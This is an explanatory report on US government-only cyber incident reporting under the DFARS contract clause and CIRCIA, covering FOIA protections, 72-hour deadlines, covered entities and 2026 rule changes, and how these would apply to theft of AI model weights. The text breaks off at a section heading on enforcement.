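# Confidential cyber incident reporting to the US government under CIRCIA and DFARS, and what it means for stolen AI model weights

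## What is a government-only breach report?

A government-only breach report is a notice that an organization must give a government body after someone breaks into its computer systems, and that the law protects from public release. Two US regimes provide for such reports. The older one is a clause that the Defense Department writes into its contracts, numbered 252.204-7012 in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the department's purchasing rulebook. Defense contractors have worked under this "DFARS clause" for more than a decade. The newer one is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which will apply to companies in fields such as energy, finance and health care. No company has to report under CIRCIA yet, because the government has not finished the rule that would put it into effect.

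Both regimes grew out of attacks on older industries. The DFARS rules followed attacks on airlines and shipping lines, and CIRCIA followed attacks on a software supplier and a fuel pipeline. AI developers now hold model weights, which foreign governments may want just as much. It is unsettled whether a developer whose weights were stolen would have to report the theft to the government, and whether it could report it only to the government.

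### Model weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. During training, a program runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model and gradually adjusts these numbers to improve the model's outputs. A large model can have hundreds of billions of weights, but they fit on a few ordinary storage drives, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's involvement.

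A state that steals weights avoids the cost of training, which can exceed a hundred million dollars for a leading model, and the need for advanced training chips that US export controls may keep it from buying. It can also retrain the copy to remove the developer's safeguards and use it for hacking or weapons research, which the developer can neither see nor stop.

Weight theft is the unauthorized copying of a model's weights out of the developer's control. The developer still has its model afterwards, its service keeps running, and the thief may never access customers' names or credit card numbers. Much of the law on breach reporting, however, applies to interrupted services or exposed personal data.

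### Who may be owed a report

A company that suffers a breach may owe a report to the government, to the people or customers harmed, and to the public or its investors. Government bodies want reports so they can warn other likely targets, pursue the intruder and work out what the country has lost. People whose data leaked need to know so they can protect themselves, for instance by freezing their credit. All fifty states require companies to notify residents when someone takes certain kinds of personal information about them, and business customers often write a similar duty into their contracts. Investors need the information to judge what their shares are worth. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, requires listed companies to describe a cyber incident in a public filing within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable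 investor would consider it important.

These duties apply at the same time, and a report to one audience seldom satisfies the duty to report to another, even within government. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, cites the federal government's own count that 22 federal agencies have cyber incident reporting requirements and only three of them recognize or accept another agency's form. State breach laws and foreign rules add more requirements, including an Indian rule with a six-hour deadline. Healey argues that efforts to merge these requirements will keep failing until governments work out which decisions each report should inform, because a report's purpose should determine its deadline and contents.

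A government-only report goes to the first audience but not to the other two. Private companies own and operate much of the country's critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), so the government depends on them to report incidents quickly, including incidents that could damage their reputation or draw scrutiny from regulators. Keeping the reports confidential reduces the harm that companies risk by reporting.

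### How the Freedom of Information Act works

A promise of confidentiality alone would not be enough to keep a breach report private, because the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request a federal agency's records. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies, and a requester who is refused can sue. Once a company sends a breach report to an agency, the agency's copy is normally a federal record that anyone can request. FOIA does not cover the company's own files because it does not apply to private businesses.

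Exemption 3 covers records that another federal statute protects. That statute must leave the agency no choice about withholding, set criteria for withholding, or name the types of material to be withheld. If Congress passed it after October 2009, it must also cite Exemption 3. The Department of Justice's *Homeland Security Law Contains New Exemption 3 Statute* (2003) had already described a "growing trend" of laws that refer directly to FOIA. Its example was the protection Congress had just given to critical infrastructure information. That protection holds even after the federal government shares the information with a state or local government that has its own open-records law.

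A well-known refusal under Exemption 3 concerned MKULTRA, the CIA's secret program of mind-control experiments. In 1977 a lawyer and a physician from the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the agency for the names of the researchers and institutions involved. The CIA refused to name the researchers and some of the institutions, citing a 1947 law that made its director responsible for protecting intelligence sources. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal in CIA v. Sims (1985).

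Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that is privileged or confidential and that an agency obtained from someone outside the government. The leading case is Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each grocery store in the country took in from food stamps, and the department refused to say. The Supreme Court agreed that the figures were exempt. It held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. Until then, many courts had also required proof that release would cause the owner substantial competitive harm.

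Exemption 3 gives a company more certainty than Exemption 4. An agency relying on Exemption 3 only has to show that the statute qualifies and covers the record. Under Exemption 4, people can dispute whether each passage is commercial and confidential, and the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the protected parts. Since 2016, an agency must also be able to foresee harm from the release before it withholds anything under Exemption 4. This requirement doesn't apply to Exemption 3.

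Congress protected CIRCIA reports more firmly than reports made under the defense regime. The U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* shields CIRCIA reports by citing Exemption 3 by its paragraph number, and it also overrides state, local and tribal open-records laws. The defense regime has no provision this direct. The statute behind part of it, in FindLaw's version, calls for "reasonable protection" of trade secrets and commercial information but does not mention FOIA, so contractors have to rely largely on Exemption 4. The Defense Department's *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, the part of the procurement rules that governs the clause, helps somewhat by acknowledging that reports may include information companies do not customarily share, and that disclosure could cause them substantial competitive harm.

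### The DFARS clause

The best-known episode behind the defense reporting rules involved military transport companies. In 2014 the Senate Armed Services Committee announced in *SASC investigation finds Chinese intrusions into key defense contractors* that hackers associated with the Chinese government had repeatedly broken into companies that move US troops and equipment, and that the responsible military command was unaware of most of the intrusions. The committee added a reporting requirement to its version of the next defense authorization act. The resulting law requires companies that the Secretary of Defense designates as critical to military transport and logistics to report every cyber incident on their networks.

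The clause had origins besides the transport intrusions. A narrower version already existed, limited to technical information with military or space uses, and an act for fiscal year 2013 had ordered contractors with security clearances to report break-ins. The Defense Department's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2015), an interim rule issued that August, expanded the existing clause to carry out both acts. The department put the rule into effect on the day of publication, without first taking public comment, citing an urgent need to learn the full scope of attacks on its contractors. It estimated that the rule might apply to 10,000 contractors.

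The clause requires contractors to report cyber incidents to the Defense Department through a dedicated website within 72 hours of discovery. It binds only companies that have signed a defense contract or subcontract containing it. The duty centers on covered defense information, which is unclassified but controlled information that a contractor handles for the department.

The duty is still in force. In July 2026 the department suspended a requirement for outside assessors to check contractors' security, but the suspension did not change any obligation in the clause, according to *What is DFARS 7012?*, a guide from PreVeil, which sells compliance products.

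### CIRCIA

CIRCIA followed two attacks on civilian targets. In the SolarWinds operation, which came to light in December 2020, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to widely used network-management software to get into federal agencies and private companies. The government learned of it largely because FireEye, a security firm, investigated its own breach and went public. Five months later, a ransomware gang attacked Colonial Pipeline, which shut down a pipeline carrying close to half of the East Coast's fuel. Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* traces the law to the worry, after these attacks, that voluntary reporting left the government unaware of major incidents. Russia's invasion of Ukraine added urgency, and CIRCIA became law within weeks, in March 2022.

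The reports will go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that coordinates protection of 16 critical infrastructure sectors. CISA has historically relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily, and CIRCIA makes much of that cooperation a legal duty. A covered company will have to report a qualifying incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

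None of this binds a company yet. Congress left CISA to decide by rule who must report and which incidents they must report. CISA published a proposal in April 2024, then missed both the statutory deadline of October 2025 for a final rule and a later target of September 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November. The draft under review is not public. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, said it was unclear how much CISA had changed the proposal in response to comments, many of which had asked for a narrower scope and a lighter burden. The statute and the 2024 proposal are therefore the best available guide to what the rule will require.

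In the meantime, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Companies may report voluntarily, and Mascellino notes that a separate program for critical infrastructure information can protect what they submit. That program is based on the same 2002 legislation the Justice Department used as its example of an Exemption 3 statute.

### A shielded report and a silenced company

CIRCIA's confidentiality protections and the DFARS clause restrict what the government may do with a report, but neither forbids the company to speak about the incident.

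The U.S. Code's restrictions on the use and disclosure of reports to CISA all fall on public bodies. Federal agencies may use what companies report only for listed purposes, such as countering a cyber threat or prosecuting the intruder. Regulators at every level of government face limits on using it against the company that reported. Courts may not admit the report as evidence, and CISA must remove the victim's identity before it passes information to other companies or the public. The Defense Department's *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), the current text of the DFARS clause, similarly requires the government to guard against unauthorized release of the contractor's information. The contractor must report, preserve evidence and give investigators access, but the clause imposes no general duty to keep the breach secret.

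Laws that silence companies work differently. When the FBI uses a national security letter to demand customer records from a phone or internet company, it can forbid the company to disclose the demand, and the company has to go to court to lift the prohibition. Defense contractors may face similar restrictions from other sources, such as the rules on classified information or a separate DFARS clause that limits what they may release about their contracts. Those restrictions apply whether or not the contractor files a breach report.

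If a developer covered by CIRCIA reports stolen weights to CISA once the rule is in effect, a journalist who requests the report under FOIA will be refused. The journalist can still ask the developer, which is free under CIRCIA to confirm the theft, decline to comment or publish a full account. Customers who sue cannot obtain the report, but they can still seek the server logs and internal emails, because the protection in court covers only material the company created solely for reporting.

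The protections for a confidential report also don't excuse a company from disclosures that other laws require. The Defense Department's clause expressly leaves a contractor's other federal reporting duties in place, so a developer could send the government a fully protected report and still have to file publicly about the same theft. If no other duty applies, the company can decide whether to disclose the theft.

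"Government-only" is also a slightly loose description of who reads the reports. The clause allows the Defense Department to share contractors' information with outside organizations that can help diagnose an incident or whose missions it may affect, and with other defense companies in an information-sharing program. CISA is to turn reports into anonymized warnings for other likely targets.

| | DFARS clause | CIRCIA |
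|---|---|---|
| Legal source | Contract clause 252.204-7012, which carries out provisions of the defense authorization acts for fiscal years 2013 and 2015 | Act of Congress of March 2022, which needs a final rule from CISA to take effect |
| Recipient | Defense Department | CISA |
| Deadline | 72 hours from discovery of the incident | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that the incident occurred; 24 hours from a ransom payment |
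| Status | In force | Not yet in force; final rule pending at the White House as of 10 November 2026 |

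## What must a defense contractor report within 72 hours?

A contractor bound by the DFARS clause must report within 72 hours any cyber incident that affects a computer system that handles covered defense information, the information itself, or the contractor's ability to provide support the military has designated as critical. The contractor must also hand over any malicious software it isolates, keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days, and give government investigators access to its equipment if they ask.

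The clause's current wording appears in *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a July memorandum from the Department of War, the current administration's name for the Defense Department. Under a class deviation, contracting officers, the officials who award and manage government contracts, use different text from the published regulation. The memorandum's version of the clause is dated June 2026, but its reporting duties are the same as those in the published version of May 2024.

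### What counts as a cyber incident

The clause defines a cyber incident as any action taken through computer networks that results in a compromise, or in "an actual or potentially adverse effect" on an information system or the information in it. An attack can therefore count before it has done any harm. For example, malicious software that a contractor finds on a server and removes before it runs may still have had a potentially adverse effect.

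A compromise is a disclosure of information to unauthorized people, or a violation of a system's security policy in which unauthorized disclosure, alteration, destruction, loss or copying "may have occurred". The result can be intentional or unintentional.

The words "may have occurred" mean that a compromise does not require proof of theft. Suppose an intruder logs in to a file server with a stolen password, and the logs don't show whether the intruder copied anything. The contractor cannot rule out copying, so this is a compromise. An employee who leaves a printed drawing on a train may also have caused a compromise, but not a cyber incident, because nobody acted through a computer network.

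To "rapidly report" an incident means to report it within 72 hours of discovering it, even if the intruder got in months earlier. The clause does not define discovery, which leaves some doubt about how certain a contractor must be before the 72 hours begin.

### Which incidents contractors must report

A contractor has to report a cyber incident only if it affects covered systems and data or operationally critical support.

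A covered contractor information system is an unclassified system that a contractor owns or operates, or that someone else operates for it, and that processes, stores or transmits covered defense information. The contractor must report an incident that affects the system even if the intruder never reached the defense information on it. An attack confined to a separate network that holds no such information is not reportable on this ground.

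Covered defense information must be of a protected type and be connected to a defense contract. One protected type is technical information, such as engineering drawings, data sets and source code, that has a military or space use and whose release is controlled. The others appear in the Controlled Unclassified Information Registry, a National Archives list of information that laws, regulations or government-wide policies require people to safeguard. Information is connected to a contract if the department identified it in the contract and supplied it to the contractor, or if the contractor collected, developed, received, used or stored it in support of the contract.

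A contractor can therefore create covered defense information itself, without any official having marked it. Before the rule was final, several commenters asked the Defense Department to limit it to information the department had marked, so that contractors would not have to judge for themselves what was covered. One wanted the rule to exclude a contractor's own information that never goes to the government. In its final rule of October 2016, the department agreed to mark or identify the information it supplied, but held that contractors must recognize and protect what they develop while doing the work.

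The department also explained that, for example, the definition covers export-controlled information when a contractor holds it in support of a defense contract, but not when it is unrelated to the department's work. This matters to any company, including AI developers, that sells similar products to military and commercial customers.

A contractor must also report an incident that affects its ability to meet contract requirements identified as operationally critical support. This support means supplies or services that the government has designated as critical for airlift, sealift, other transport or logistics, and that are essential to mobilizing, deploying or sustaining the armed forces in a contingency operation. The duty to report applies even if the intruder touched no sensitive data. For example, a shipping line that carries military cargo may have to report an attack that shuts down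 its booking system and prevents it from loading ships.

One commenter objected that the department's interim rules did not specify where to find these designations. The procedures attached to the Department of War memorandum require the military office that needs the work to tell the contracting officer when a contract will involve operationally critical support or covered defense information, and to identify that support or information in the description of the work.

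### From the first review to the damage assessment

A contractor that discovers a reportable incident must review its systems for evidence that someone compromised covered defense information, and identify the affected computers, servers, data and user accounts. The review covers the systems involved in the incident and any others on the contractor's network that the intruder may have reached. The clause does not extend the 72-hour deadline for this review, so a contractor may have to file before it knows what the intruder took.

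Contractors file the report through DIBNet, a Defense Department website for military suppliers. Filing requires a "medium assurance certificate", a digital credential that identifies the submitter. A company that waits until a breach to apply for one will lose part of its 72 hours. The website, rather than the clause, lists the required details. The clause treats the report as information created by or for the department, which gives the department more freedom to share it.

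If the contractor finds and isolates malicious software, it must send a sample to the department's Cyber Crime Center. The clause forbids sending the sample to the contracting officer, whose computer it might infect.

The contractor must then preserve images, or complete copies, of all the systems it knows were affected, along with relevant monitoring data such as recordings of network traffic. It must keep them for at least 90 days after submitting the report, to give the department time to request them or decline. Without this duty, a contractor could wipe and rebuild its servers to get back to work and destroy the evidence of what the intruder did.

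If the department asks, the contractor must also give it access to any further information or equipment needed for a forensic analysis, meaning a technical reconstruction of the attack. If the department then decides to conduct a damage assessment to establish what the loss means for its programs, the contracting officer asks the contractor for the material it has preserved.

Under Department of War procedures, the Cyber Crime Center emails an encrypted copy of the contractor's report to the contracting officers whose contracts it lists, and they alert the military offices that depend on those contracts. If an incident affects several contracts, the department picks one contracting officer to deal with the contractor. Before a damage assessment starts, that officer must check that each listed contract contains the clause. If one does not, the assessment may count as a change to the contract,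 which could entitle the contractor to extra payment.

An office may also ask whether the contractor was meeting its security obligations at the time. The contracting officer must then consult the department's cybersecurity staff and ask the contractor how it had implemented the required protections. Officials cannot treat the report by itself as evidence that the contractor's security was inadequate, a rule that also appears in the Defense Department's published regulation. They must consider the incident as part of an overall assessment.

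The Department of Defense's *Information Collection Requirements; Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS)* (2026), a notice published in January, estimates that 1,971 companies and other organizations will make 16,223 submissions a year under these rules, at an average of about 25 minutes each. The total also includes requests to depart from security requirements and bidders' statements about whether they expect to use cloud services, so it doesn't show how many incidents contractors report. Many of these submissions are simple, which probably explains the short average.

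### Subcontractors and off-the-shelf products

Defense contractors often pass sensitive drawings and data to smaller suppliers. A contractor must include the clause in any subcontract for operationally critical support or for work that will involve covered defense information, and may change only the names of the parties. It must decide whether the information a supplier needs still qualifies as covered defense information, consulting the contracting officer if necessary. The clause does not pass to subcontractors that do only fundamental research, because the department defines such research as involving no covered defense information.

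A subcontractor reports directly to the Defense Department, whose system assigns the report a number. The subcontractor must give that number to the company that hired it, and the number is
passed up the chain to the prime contractor, which holds the contract with the department. The prime contractor therefore learns that a supplier has reported an incident, but the clause does not entitle it to read the report.

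Contracting officers leave the clause out of contracts solely for commercially available off-the-shelf items, which are products sold in quantity on the ordinary market and supplied to the government unmodified, such as standard office software. One commenter on the interim rules recommended exempting contracts for all commercial products, but the Defense Department adopted the narrower exemption in 2016. The clause therefore still belongs in a contract for a commercial product that the seller has adapted for the military, or for an off-the-shelf product together with other work.

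The exemption is so narrow that many companies have the clause in their contracts but handle no covered defense information. These companies have nothing to report under the clause unless they provide operationally critical support. A company therefore needs to know both whether its contract contains the clause and which of its systems hold covered defense information.

### The statutes beneath the clause

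The clause carries out two laws that Congress has since placed in Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which governs the armed forces. Section 391 contains the duty that followed the intrusions into military transport companies. Section 393 contains the older duty for cleared contractors, private companies the department has approved to handle classified information. Each section directs the Secretary of Defense to set reporting procedures.

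| | Who must report | What they must report |
|---|---|---|
| Section 391 | Companies that the Secretary designates as critical sources of military transport or logistics support | Every cyber incident on any of their networks or information systems |
| Section 393 | Companies cleared to handle classified information | Every successful penetration of a network that holds information created by or for the department and requires enhanced protection |
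| DFARS clause | Contractors and subcontractors whose agreements contain the clause | Cyber incidents that affect covered systems, covered defense information or operationally critical support |

The clause is broader than section 393 because it binds contractors that have no security clearance and covers attempts with only a potentially adverse effect, while section 393 requires a successful penetration. Section 391 is broader than the clause in one respect. Under its wording, a designated shipping company would have to report an attack even on a network unrelated to its military work.

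Both sections call for companies to report "rapidly", and the department set the limit at 72 hours. The sections also specify some of what a report must contain. A cleared contractor must describe how the intruder got in, supply a sample of any malicious software it has isolated, and summarize any department information the intruder may have compromised. A transport or logistics company must provide similar details, and FindLaw's text of section 391 also requires it to assess how the incident affects its ability to fulfill its contracts.

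The statutes also limit what investigators can demand. A company must provide access to its equipment and information only so that the department can determine whether someone removed information created by or for the department, and if so, which information. The clause requires access to whatever is "necessary to conduct a forensic analysis" and does not repeat this limit. A cleared or designated contractor could cite the statute if it considered a request too broad, but a contractor in neither group could rely only on the wording of the clause.

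Both sections also protect companies from lawsuits over their compliance with the reporting procedures, except in cases of willful misconduct.

### The separate clause for cloud services

DFARS clause 252.239-7010, *Cloud Computing Services* (2023), imposes an additional reporting duty on contractors that use cloud computing to provide information technology services under a Defense Department contract. It defines cloud computing to include software that customers use over the internet, which could cover access to an AI model running on the developer's servers.

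Under the cloud clause, the contractor must report all cyber incidents related to the cloud service through the same DIBNet website, even if they do not affect covered defense information. The clause does not set a deadline in hours, but a contractor whose contract contains both clauses must still report any incident that falls under the main clause within 72 hours.

The duties that follow a report are nearly identical. The provider must submit malicious software, preserve system images for at least 90 days, allow access for forensic analysis and support a damage assessment. It must also include the clause in every subcontract that involves or may involve cloud services. Because the provider holds the government's own data, it must also normally keep that data in the United States and promptly tell the contracting officer if anyone else seeks access to it, including through a warrant or subpoena.

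The main clause covers a different situation, where a contractor rents cloud storage for its own defense work. If a company designing an aircraft part keeps covered drawings with an outside cloud provider, it must make sure the provider meets security requirements equivalent to the "Moderate" level of FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services. The company must also make sure the provider complies with the main clause's requirements for reporting incidents, preserving evidence and giving investigators access.

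### What changed in 2026

In 2026 the department moved the rules around the clause to a different part of its purchasing rulebook and suspended the next phase of a related certification program, but neither step changed what contractors must report.

The reorganization is part of a wider rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing. The Department of War's *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations* lists dozens of memoranda, starting on 18 December 2025, that replace the department's supplement to the FAR part by part. According to the law firm Miles & Stockbridge's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*, the instructions on when to use the clause moved from subpart 204.73 to section 240.370 on 1 February 2026, but the clause kept its number and its reporting requirements. The department deleted a separate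 provision on security assessments and renumbered another.

The department made these changes through temporary deviations, so they do not yet appear in the published regulation. Making them permanent requires a formal rulemaking with public comment, which Miles & Stockbridge expects to take a few years. Until then, contractors will probably see both old and new provisions in their contracts. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 39* also keeps the cloud clause, with the same January 2023 date and reporting duty.

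On 13 July, the Department of War's chief information officer suspended the second phase of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a program for checking whether contractors protect sensitive information as their contracts require. That phase was due to begin in November 2026, with wider use of outside assessors. Military offices may still require contractors to assess themselves. Under the department's memorandum, contracting officers must remove the suspended requirements from open solicitations as soon as practicable, and from existing contracts before extending them or at the next routine amendment.

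The same memorandum requires contractors to keep meeting the DFARS clause's security standard, which is a set of protections published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

### Pending rules for civilian contractors

The government now plans to apply similar requirements to companies that work for civilian agencies. Starks (2026) reported in October, in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line*, that a proposed rule would require contractors to report unauthorized access to controlled unclassified information within 72 hours of discovery. Such information includes Social Security numbers, details of weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and much of what the Defense Department already protects. The proposal would also extend the NIST security standard to many more contractors.

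The government published the proposal in June 2026 as part of the FAR rewrite. A January 2025 version gave contractors eight hours and also required them to report suspected incidents. The new 72-hour deadline matches those in the Defense Department's clause and CIRCIA.

Some industry groups still consider the deadline too short. The Aerospace Industries Association asked for 30 calendar days, arguing that 72 hours would be difficult and costly to meet. A month would give companies time to establish what happened, but agencies could then do much less to warn other targets. An unnamed industry source told Starks that 72 hours was largely a policy decision reached after long consultation between government and industry.

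The Chamber of Commerce welcomed the longer deadline but objected that contractors would apparently have to report to a contact at each agency rather than to one central office. A company that kept several agencies' data on the same server might then have to send several reports about one break-in. Susan Cassidy, a Covington lawyer who advises government contractors, told Starks it was unclear whether civilian and Defense Department reports would remain separate.

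Contractors may also struggle to tell which of their information the rule covers. According to the industry source, agencies do not always mark controlled unclassified information clearly, and many contractors are unsure what qualifies. Commenters on the Defense Department's rule made much the same complaint before 2016. A contractor that does not know it holds protected information may not realize it has an incident to report.

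Procurement lawyers told Starks that the final rule could come as soon as the end of 2026 and would probably arrive before President Trump's term ends.

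## What will critical-infrastructure companies have to report to CISA?

Once CIRCIA's final rule takes effect, the organizations it applies to, called "covered entities", will have to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA's April 2024 proposal defines which organizations are covered and how much harm makes an incident substantial, but the final rule may change both definitions. As proposed, the rule would cover about 316,000 organizations.

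### What the statute fixes

CIRCIA, whose text is in the U.S. Code's *Cyber Incident Reporting* (2022), bars CISA from requiring a report sooner than 72 hours after a covered entity reasonably believes an incident has occurred. The DFARS clause counts from discovery instead, so a defense contractor could face two slightly different deadlines for the same break-in.

A company must report a ransom payment even if the attack was too minor to be reportable. If it pays before its 72-hour deadline for reporting an attack, it can cover the attack and the payment in one report. If it hires another firm to make the payment, the company still has to report it, and the firm must tell the company about that duty.

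Companies seldom know the full extent of a break-in after three days. Covered entities must promptly send a supplemental report when substantial new or different information becomes available, or when they pay a ransom after their first report. For example, a company that reports a break-in and learns a week later that the intruder copied customer files would have to report again. The duty ends when the company notifies CISA that the incident is over and fully resolved.

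The statute also limits whom CISA can cover. A covered entity must belong to one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors in a 2013 presidential directive. When CISA defines covered entities, it must consider what harm the country would suffer if an attacker disrupted or compromised them, how likely attackers are to target them, and how far damage or unauthorized access to them would help someone disrupt critical infrastructure. Congress set a minimum level of harm for reportable incidents, which CISA may raise but not lower.

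| | Fixed by the statute | CISA's 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Organizations in the 16 sectors that meet CISA's definition | Those too large to be small businesses, and those that meet a sector-based criterion |
| Which incidents | Those that cause at least a minimum level of harm | Those that cause any of four kinds of harm |
| Deadlines | 72 hours for incidents, 24 hours for ransom payments, "promptly" for updates | The same, with 24 hours for updates about ransom payments |
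| Preserving evidence | Required, for a period the rule sets | At least two years after the latest required report |

### Two ways to become a covered entity

CISA's proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), would cover an organization in a critical infrastructure sector if it is large enough or meets a sector-specific criterion.

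The size test uses the Small Business Administration's limits for small businesses, which vary by industry and are usually based on employee count or annual revenue. An organization above the limit for its industry is a covered entity, even if it does nothing especially critical within its sector.

The sector-based criteria apply even to small businesses. They cover, for example, hospitals with at least 100 beds, water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, and local governments with at least 50,000 residents. An organization can meet a criterion even if it considers itself part of a different sector. Some sectors, such as food and agriculture, have no criterion of their own, so a food company would normally be covered only because of its size.

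An organization meets the criterion for information technology if it does any of the following:

- It knowingly provides or supports information technology hardware, software, systems or services for the federal government.
- It has developed, and still sells, licenses or maintains, software with certain security-sensitive attributes.
- It is an original manufacturer, vendor or integrator of components for operational technology, the hardware and software that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines.
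- It performs functions related to domain name operations, which let computers find websites by name.

The item on federal customers could cover a very small supplier, because it sets no minimum value for the sale. The word "knowingly" probably excludes a company that doesn't know its product is reaching an agency through a reseller.

Software is security-sensitive under the proposal if it has at least one of these attributes:

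- It runs by design with elevated privilege, meaning more control over a computer than ordinary programs have, or it manages such privileges.
- It has direct or privileged access to networking or computing resources.
- Its purpose is to control access to data or operational technology.
- It performs a function critical to trust.
- It operates outside normal trust boundaries with privileged access.

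These attributes match the definition of critical software that NIST published in 2021, after the SolarWinds attack. Operating systems and antivirus programs are typical examples of such software. The proposal also covers software that directly depends on a component with one of the attributes, even if another company wrote that component.

The criterion for the defense industrial base, the companies that supply the military, covers the contractors and subcontractors that the DFARS clause requires to report cyber incidents to the Defense Department. These companies provide operationally critical support or process, store or transmit covered defense information. A ten-person machine shop with controlled drawings of a missile part would therefore be a covered entity.

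*US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) puts the number of such contractors at 72,000, which makes them the largest group covered by a sector-based criterion. The Defense Department estimated 10,000 in 2015.

CIRCIA would also require these contractors to report more, because the proposed rule applies to all of a covered entity's systems, not only those that handle covered defense information. If ransomware shut down the machine shop's billing and ordering system for a week, the shop might have to report it to CISA but not to the Defense Department.

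### What makes an incident substantial

The proposal defines a cyber incident as an event that actually jeopardizes an information system, or the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the information on it, without lawful authority. The incident is substantial, and a covered entity must report it, if it leads to any one of these harms:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of the entity's information system or network
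- a serious impact on the safety and resiliency of its operational systems and processes
- a disruption of its ability to engage in business or industrial operations, or to deliver goods or services
- unauthorized access to its systems, or to nonpublic information in them, through a compromised cloud provider, managed service provider or other outside data host, or through a supply chain compromise

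Data theft is mainly a loss of confidentiality. Whether the loss is substantial depends on factors such as the type and volume of data and how long the intruder had access. CISA would typically count a large data breach, an "otherwise meaningful exfiltration of data" (copying data out of a system), or persistent access by an outsider. Even brief access could be enough if the intruder reached something especially valuable, such as administrators' passwords. A smaller theft could become reportable later if the thief leaked the data or credibly threatened to. The proposal sets no threshold in files or gigabytes, so companies would have to judge what is meaningful.

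A loss of availability means people cannot use a system when they need it. An attack that keeps customers out of a company's service for an extended period would typically count, but one that takes down its public website for a few minutes would not. Even that short outage could be significant for a company whose website is its main product, such as a webmail provider.

An incident can affect safety without involving industrial machinery. CISA's examples include an attack that noticeably raises the risk of a hazardous chemical release and one that stops a phone company from delivering 911 calls. Its example of disrupted business is a hospital that cannot operate because ransomware hit the company that supplies its medical records software. The hospital would have to report the incident, and the software company might also have to if it is a covered entity.

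A company must report any unauthorized access to its network that comes through a supplier, such as a hacked cloud provider, even if the intruder did little there. CISA explains that an attack on one supplier can harm the whole country even when each customer suffers only slightly, as in the SolarWinds operation. It needs reports from many victims to see how far such an attack has spread. If the intruder instead gets in through a flaw in the company's own code, the company must report only if the incident causes one of the other harms.

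The harm must also have actually happened, so the proposal excludes blocked phishing emails, failed login attempts, and missing passwords that the company cancels before anyone uses them. The DFARS clause is stricter on this point, so a contractor that stops an attack before it does harm may have to report it to the Defense Department but not to CISA.

A company must report an incident while it is still investigating the cause if it reasonably believes that the harm resulted from unauthorized activity. CISA argues that it could not warn other targets in time if companies waited for confirmation. The proposal excludes lawful government activity, such as a search under a warrant, and good-faith security testing at the owner's request. It also excludes a threat to disrupt a system unless the company pays, although the company would have to report any substantial incident that followed.

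### What a report contains

Companies would file through a form on CISA's website, or could authorize a law firm, insurer or security company to file for them. The company remains responsible if its representative misses the deadline.

The report must describe the affected systems, when the incident began, how the intruder got in and what defenses were in place. It must also identify the categories of information that an unauthorized person accessed or acquired, and include any contact details the company has for the suspected attacker. The company must also state whether an affected system supports the intelligence community or holds classified information, and send CISA any samples it has of the malicious software. Companies need to supply only what is available and applicable, so a first report can omit many details that are added later.

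The proposal would also require covered entities to preserve records of the incident for at least two years after their latest required report, compared with at least 90 days under the DFARS clause. The records would include system logs, messages exchanged with the attacker and any investigators' reports. For stolen data, they would include file names, the amount taken and evidence of the copying. A company would not have to create records it doesn't have, so one that never logged outgoing traffic might be unable to show how much an intruder took.

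### Companies that already report to another agency

Congress included an exception for companies that already report the same incident to another federal agency. A law, regulation or contract must require the other report, which must contain substantially similar information and be due within a substantially similar time. The exception takes effect only once CISA and the other agency have an agreement and a way to share the reports.

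The agreement is necessary because CISA can't use a report made to another agency until CISA receives it. Under the proposal, the other agency must be able to pass the report on before the company's CIRCIA deadline. CISA would publish each agreement on its website, and a company could rely on one only after CISA had posted notice of it. The company would have to check that the agreement covered its report and still preserve records for two years.

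It is unclear whether the Defense Department has such an agreement with CISA. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) says the 2024 proposal did not identify any existing reporting requirement that would satisfy the exception. Defense contractors will probably have to report the same incident twice unless CISA announces an agreement.

The DFARS clause looks like a good candidate because it is a contractual duty with a 72-hour deadline. But a contractor that took all 72 hours to report to the Defense Department could leave the department no time to forward the report before the CIRCIA deadline. An agreement would need to require almost immediate sharing, or the department would have to ask for reports sooner. CISA would also check whether the two forms' questions are "functionally equivalent".

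Even without an agreement, CISA should eventually receive the contractor's report to the Defense Department. When the final rule takes effect, the U.S. Code will require every federal agency that receives a cyber incident report to give it to CISA within 24 hours. This does not excuse the company from filing its own report to CISA.

The proposal has two other exceptions. Federal agencies that already report to CISA under a separate law don't have to report again, and certain organizations that run the internet's domain name system don't have to report.

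### How CISA can enforce the duty

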